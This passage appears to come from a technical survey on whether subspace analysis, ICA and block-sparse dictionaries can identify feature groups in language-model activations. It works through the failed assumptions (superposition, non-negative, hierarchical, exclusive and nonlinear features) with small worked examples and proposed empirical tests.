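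*Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) uses the objects in images to guide the learning of groups. In a comparison of four methods with 75 groups each, its groups were the most consistent in responding to one kind of content across images. For example, one group responded to baseball gloves. Groups can be this consistent and still depend on one another.

In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026), group sparsity applies to groups of image patches from the same region rather than groups of features. The penalty encourages the patches in a group to share a few latents, but it does not organise the latents into subspaces.

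### ICA on activations

Researchers have also applied ordinary ICA to language models. *ICA Lens* (2026) fits it separately at each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, using a million activations per model. *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features* (2024) applies it to Llama 3 70B and interprets one component as grammar.

In the 2024 paper, ICA components of word embeddings (the vectors that represent words) almost always have a clear meaning at only one end. If this reflects skewed distributions, third-order cumulants could help identify single directions, as they do for skewed variance-dependent sources.

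A brief literature search found no study that applied independent subspace analysis or topographic ICA to a language model's activations. The closest work is the topographic autoencoder that Keller and colleagues trained on features from a trained AlexNet. Applying subspace analysis would not require a new algorithm, because the first step of the two-step method is ordinary ICA and only the second step, grouping its outputs, is missing.

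## Which assumptions of these models fail for network features?

Subspace analysis returns groups for any set of activations, but the uniqueness theorems guarantee that these are the true groups only if the mixture is linear, the groups are independent, and there are as many sources as dimensions. Models that recover single directions relax independence, but most still require pairwise mean independence. Network features probably violate several of these assumptions. For each violation, a weaker model could still apply, and measurements on the activations can help decide whether it does.

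### More features than dimensions

Many researchers think a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, which is called superposition. If they are right, whitening no longer reduces the problem to a rotation, because a space of d dimensions can have at most d mutually perpendicular directions. The subspace theorems of Theis and of Garrote-López and Stephenson do not cover this case, and Ribot and colleagues list it as an open problem for mean independence.

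The extra features are less of a problem when the sources are fully independent. If none of the sources is Gaussian, the data determine the mixing matrix if and only if no two of its columns are parallel, however many columns there are. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) proves that the column directions remain identifiable when Gaussian noise is added to the data. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024) settles the case of one Gaussian source. For d-dimensional data, a generic mixing matrix is identifiable with up to d(d − 1)/2 sources and not identifiable with more than d(d − 1)/2 + 1. In a layer with 768 dimensions, the limit is about 294,500 sources.

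But Wang and Seigal point out that knowing the mixing matrix is no longer enough to recover the sources. Suppose three sources have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The observation (1, 1) could come from the first two sources together or from the third alone.

Sparsity can resolve this. If only one source is active at a time, the observation must come from the third. *Block-Sparse Recovery via Convex Optimization* (2011) shows that, for a known dictionary of blocks, every combination of s blocks uniquely determines the active blocks and their contributions if and only if no nonzero combination of contributions from 2s blocks adds up to zero.

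When the dictionary is unknown too, Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, give conditions under which sparse data determine both the single directions and the codes. Kong and Lucey (2015), in *On the Uniqueness of Group Sparse Coding*, extend this approach to blocks. They compare two dictionaries with the same number of blocks, all of the same dimension, and assume that

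- any 2s blocks of the first dictionary are linearly independent, and
- the second dictionary can reproduce everything that the first can produce with s active blocks, also using only s blocks.

The two dictionaries then differ only by the block ambiguity. The blocks need not be statistically independent, and their dimensions can add up to far more than the dimension of the space.

The case s = 1 shows why this works. Suppose every activation lies in one of three planes in a four-dimensional space. The planes have six axes, two more than the space has dimensions. Any other plane through the origin shares at most a line with a true plane, so a finite number of other planes cannot cover the true plane. A second dictionary of three planes that reproduces all the data must therefore contain the same three. For larger s, Kong and Lucey first match the spans of whole combinations and then intersect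 them. For example, the combinations {1, 2} and {1, 3} share only block 1.

A researcher cannot check that every set of 2s blocks in a large dictionary is linearly independent, where s is the number of active blocks, but comparing pairs of blocks can be enough. Let μ be the largest cosine between a direction in one block and a direction in another. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* assumes s < ½(1 + 1/μ), which guarantees this independence. With eight active blocks, μ has to be below 1/15. The paper's proof that training recovers a subspace covers only an idealised case with a single feature.

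Training may also fail to find the solution even when it is unique. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram built artificial activations in 128 dimensions from 64 line segments and 64 curved shapes, with four active at a time. Their block dictionary explained 77% of the variance of the average feature, whether the features were active independently or tended to occur together. Methods that group the latents of an ordinary sparse autoencoder by their activity did worse when features tended to occur together. One method's score fell from 60% to 41%, and another's from 65% to 59%.

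Some features still split across two blocks, even when there were as many blocks as features. Every feature had a single block to itself in at least one of ten training runs, so the splits probably came from training rather than the data. However, this test did not meet Kong and Lucey's equal-size condition, because the blocks had three dimensions and a line segment needs only one. When Jerpelea and Ananthram provided blocks of different sizes, training failed to match them to the features, although the correct match would have lowered the loss.

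Repeating training on real activations is therefore a useful but one-sided test. If two runs reconstruct the data equally well with different subspaces, at least one has not found the true blocks. If the subspaces match, both might still be wrong because of a shared bias in the training method.

Independence between groups may offer another way to prove a theorem. The cumulants of independent groups add up, so the cumulant tensor of the data is a sum with one term per group, even when the groups have more dimensions in total than the data. Each term involves only the few dimensions of its group. *Tensor Decomposition for Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (2016) explains that such a sum can be unique up to the order of the terms and a change of basis within each term, which is the block ambiguity again. For network features, one would still have to show that their cumulants meet the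 conditions for uniqueness.

### Features that are never negative

The latents of a sparse autoencoder are usually zero or positive, so two latents that tend to be active together are linearly correlated. Suppose each of two latents equals 1 on 10% of tokens and 0 on the rest, and both equal 1 on 5% of tokens. Their covariance is 0.05 − 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.04. Each has variance 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.09, so their correlation is 0.04/0.09 = 0.44.

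Giving each feature a random sign, independent of everything else, makes the covariance of the features 0. Their squares don't change, so the covariance of the energies is still 0.04. Only the pair with random signs fits topographic ICA and the other variance-dependent models.

The table extends the calculation to other kinds of on/off pairs. Both features are on for 10% of tokens in every row except the last, where the second feature is on for 2%.

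| Pair | Both on | Correlation | Mean of the second when the first is on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 0 | 0.10 |
| Often together | 5% | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Never together | 0% | −0.11 | 0 |
| Second implies first | 2% | 0.43 | 0.20 |

With random signs, the correlation column would instead show the correlation of the energies, and every mean in the last column would be 0.

The linear correlation violates whitening's assumption that the sources are uncorrelated. For the pair that is often on together, the true directions in the whitened data are 116 degrees apart instead of 90. No orthogonal matrix contains both directions, so a method that searches only among rotations cannot find them both, even with unlimited data.

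An energy correlation between two latents is also weak evidence for topographic ICA. Squaring a feature that is either 0 or 1 leaves it unchanged, so the energy correlation between two such features equals their ordinary correlation. A better test compares the average of one feature when the other is on with its average when the other is off. Mean independence requires these averages to be equal, but in the example they are 0.50 and 0.056.

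Some of the missing signs may be an artefact of the dictionary. A network could use both signs of a direction, for example positive for praise and negative for criticism. A sparse autoencoder would need two latents with opposite directions to represent this. Fel and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing negative coordinates inside a block, since a non-negative code would confine each block to a cone. With an existing autoencoder, a researcher could find pairs of latents whose directions have a cosine near −1, subtract one activation from the other, and repeat the comparison of averages with these signed features.

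If the correlation remains, the analyst needs a model that allows it. Correlated topographic analysis and Sasaki's version with learned links both do, but they still assume as many sources as dimensions. Xu and colleagues' method uses several datasets in which the strengths of the sources change but their correlations do not. On/off features are unlikely to meet this condition. If both features in the example became twice as common and occurred together twice as often, their correlation would fall from 0.44 to 0.375.

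The other option is to put correlated features in the same group and recover only their subspace. This requires the group as a whole to be independent of the other groups.

### General and specific features

Suppose a network has a dog feature that is on for 10% of tokens and a poodle feature that is on for 2%. Every poodle is a dog, so the expected value of the dog feature rises from 0.1 to 1 when the poodle feature is on, and the expected value of the poodle feature rises from 0.02 to 0.2 when the dog feature is on. Pairwise mean independence therefore fails in both directions.

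A change of variables can restore one of the two conditions. Let a be the direction for dogs and b the extra direction for poodles, so that together they contribute a · dog + b · poodle. This equals

(a + 0.2b) · dog + b · (poodle − 0.2 · dog).

The new second source averages 0 whether or not the dog feature is on. But it is nonzero only when the dog feature is on, so knowing its value still changes the expected value of the first source. Ribot and colleagues showed that, for two sources, one condition is generally not enough for a fourth-order cumulant tensor to determine the directions.

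Sparsity doesn't identify the two features either. The contributions are always 0, a or a + b. A dictionary with the directions a and b uses 0.12 latents per token on average for this pair. One with a and a + b uses only 0.10, because a poodle then needs one latent instead of two. The sparser dictionary therefore has a "dog" latent that is off for poodles, a problem known as absorption. Kong and Lucey's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when every combination of features is possible, and a poodle is always a dog.

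Both dictionaries span the same plane, so a subspace model that groups the two features avoids the ambiguity. In experiments on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi found less absorption with their subspace method than with ordinary sparse autoencoders, although its reconstruction was less accurate in the GPT-2 comparison.

Sources in a hierarchy can still be mean independent. Ribot and colleagues describe a tree in which every node has an independent random factor with mean zero. Each source sits at the end of a branch and equals the product of all the factors on the path from the root. If a factor near the root is zero, every source beyond it is also zero. The sources are nevertheless pairwise mean independent, because each source's last factor has mean zero and is independent of all the other factors.

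The single directions are therefore recoverable in principle if a general feature controls only whether more specific features are active, and not their signs. One can test this by measuring the mean and variance of each specific feature's signed value, both when the general feature is on and when it is off. Means near zero in both cases, with different variances, would suggest a variance-dependent model. If the means differ, the features belong in a common subspace.

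### Features that exclude one another

The three values 0, a and a + b could also come from two mutually exclusive features, "poodle" and "other dog", instead of a general feature and a specific one. The activations are identical in both cases, so no statistic computed from them can distinguish the two interpretations.

Changing the activations may help show whether the network uses a separate direction for dogs. If it does, removing that direction from the activation should affect how the network handles every breed in a similar way. The distribution alone does not show how the network uses the feature.

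Features that never occur together have negatively correlated energies. For two features that are each on for 10% of tokens, the correlation is −0.11. Topographic ICA cannot represent negative energy correlations and would tend to place such features far apart on the grid, as if they were unrelated.

The negative correlation is easy to overlook in rare families. Suppose a token names a day of the week 10% of the time, and the seven days are equally common. The features for two different days correlate at only about −0.014 over all tokens, but at about −0.17 over the tokens that name a day. A researcher looking for exclusive families should measure correlations only on tokens where some member of the family is active.

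How much can be recovered depends on the features' signs. If exclusive features take positive and negative values equally often, they are variance-dependent and so pairwise mean independent. Their directions may still be ambiguous, as in the four-point example from the first section, where only time order could resolve the ambiguity. Tokens are also ordered, so the lagged energies in the Hyvärinen–Hurri criterion could help identify the directions if features tend to stay active over several tokens.

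If the features are never negative, mean independence fails, because knowing that one is on lowers the expected value of the others to zero. The natural choice is then a subspace that contains the whole family of features. Block dictionaries can also accommodate such a family, but they assume that each block is active or inactive as a whole, as *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) states. If a block's coordinates could switch on independently, its norm would no longer measure the presence of one feature, and the block would split into separate features.

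Exclusive features pass this test because exactly one of them is on whenever the family is active, so the norm still indicates that the family is present. Subspace analysis also requires the family to be independent of the others. To check this, one can estimate the mutual information between two families, including whether each is active. A family for dog breeds and one for dog food would probably not be independent, because they tend to be active in the same texts. The block-sparse model could still apply to them, as long as every combination of the two sometimes occurs.

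### Mixtures that are not linear

Linearity fails only when one family's contribution to the activation depends on the state of another. A family can therefore be curved, as when the days of the week lie on a circle, while the activation is still a sum of contributions from different families.

A simple experiment can test this with four prompts that combine two values of one property with two values of another. Let h₀₀, h₀₁, h₁₀ and h₁₁ be the resulting activations. If the contributions add up, then

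h₁₁ − h₁₀ − h₀₁ + h₀₀ = 0.

A large difference would show that these two properties do not simply add. The mixture could still be linear, because the network might have a third feature for the combination, such as one for "hot dog" in addition to those for "hot" and "dog".

If the mixture is an unknown nonlinear function, x = f(s), independence is no longer enough to identify the sources. Without further assumptions, there are infinitely many ways to mix the true sources into new variables that are also independent.

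*Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (Zheng and Zhang, 2023) uses extra information to identify sources when some of them form groups. This information is an observed auxiliary variable u, such as a label for the kind of data, that changes the distribution of the grouped sources. The groups must be independent of one another for each value of u. If u has at least 2n + 1 values for n grouped sources, and these values change the distributions in sufficiently different ways, the data determine the groups up to their order and an invertible transformation within each group. This is the block ambiguity again, except that the transformation can now be nonlinear. It could bend a circle into another closed curve, so the shape of a family would no longer be meaningful.

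For ten grouped sources, this requires 21 values of u. In a language model, these values could be 21 kinds of text, such as news, computer code and poetry. Sources outside the groups need not change with u, but they must satisfy a condition called structural sparsity, which means that each must be the only source outside the groups that influences every variable in some set of observed variables.

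Zheng and Zhang's theorem about groups of sources assumes that f never maps two different sets of source values to the same observation and that there are more observed variables than sources. The second assumption fails in superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Their main simulations also tested their theorems about single sources, not this one.

A later result allows the hidden variables to depend on one another in any way and needs no auxiliary variable. In *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) group hidden variables into regions according to which observed variables they influence. If s₁ and s₂ influence x₁, while s₂ and s₃ influence x₂, then s₂ belongs to the overlap, and s₁ and s₃ each belong to a region that influences only one observed variable. The paper proves that the data determine these regions separately, again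 up to an invertible transformation inside each region. The estimate must use as few links between hidden and observed variables as possible, and the map from hidden to observed variables must again be smooth and never send two different sets of hidden values to the same observation.

The theorem's usefulness for a network depends on which units each feature influences. If every feature influences every unit, all the features fall into a single region and the theorem can't be used to separate them. A researcher could estimate which features influence which units by changing one property of the input at a time and recording which units respond. The result would be informative only if different properties affected clearly different sets of units.
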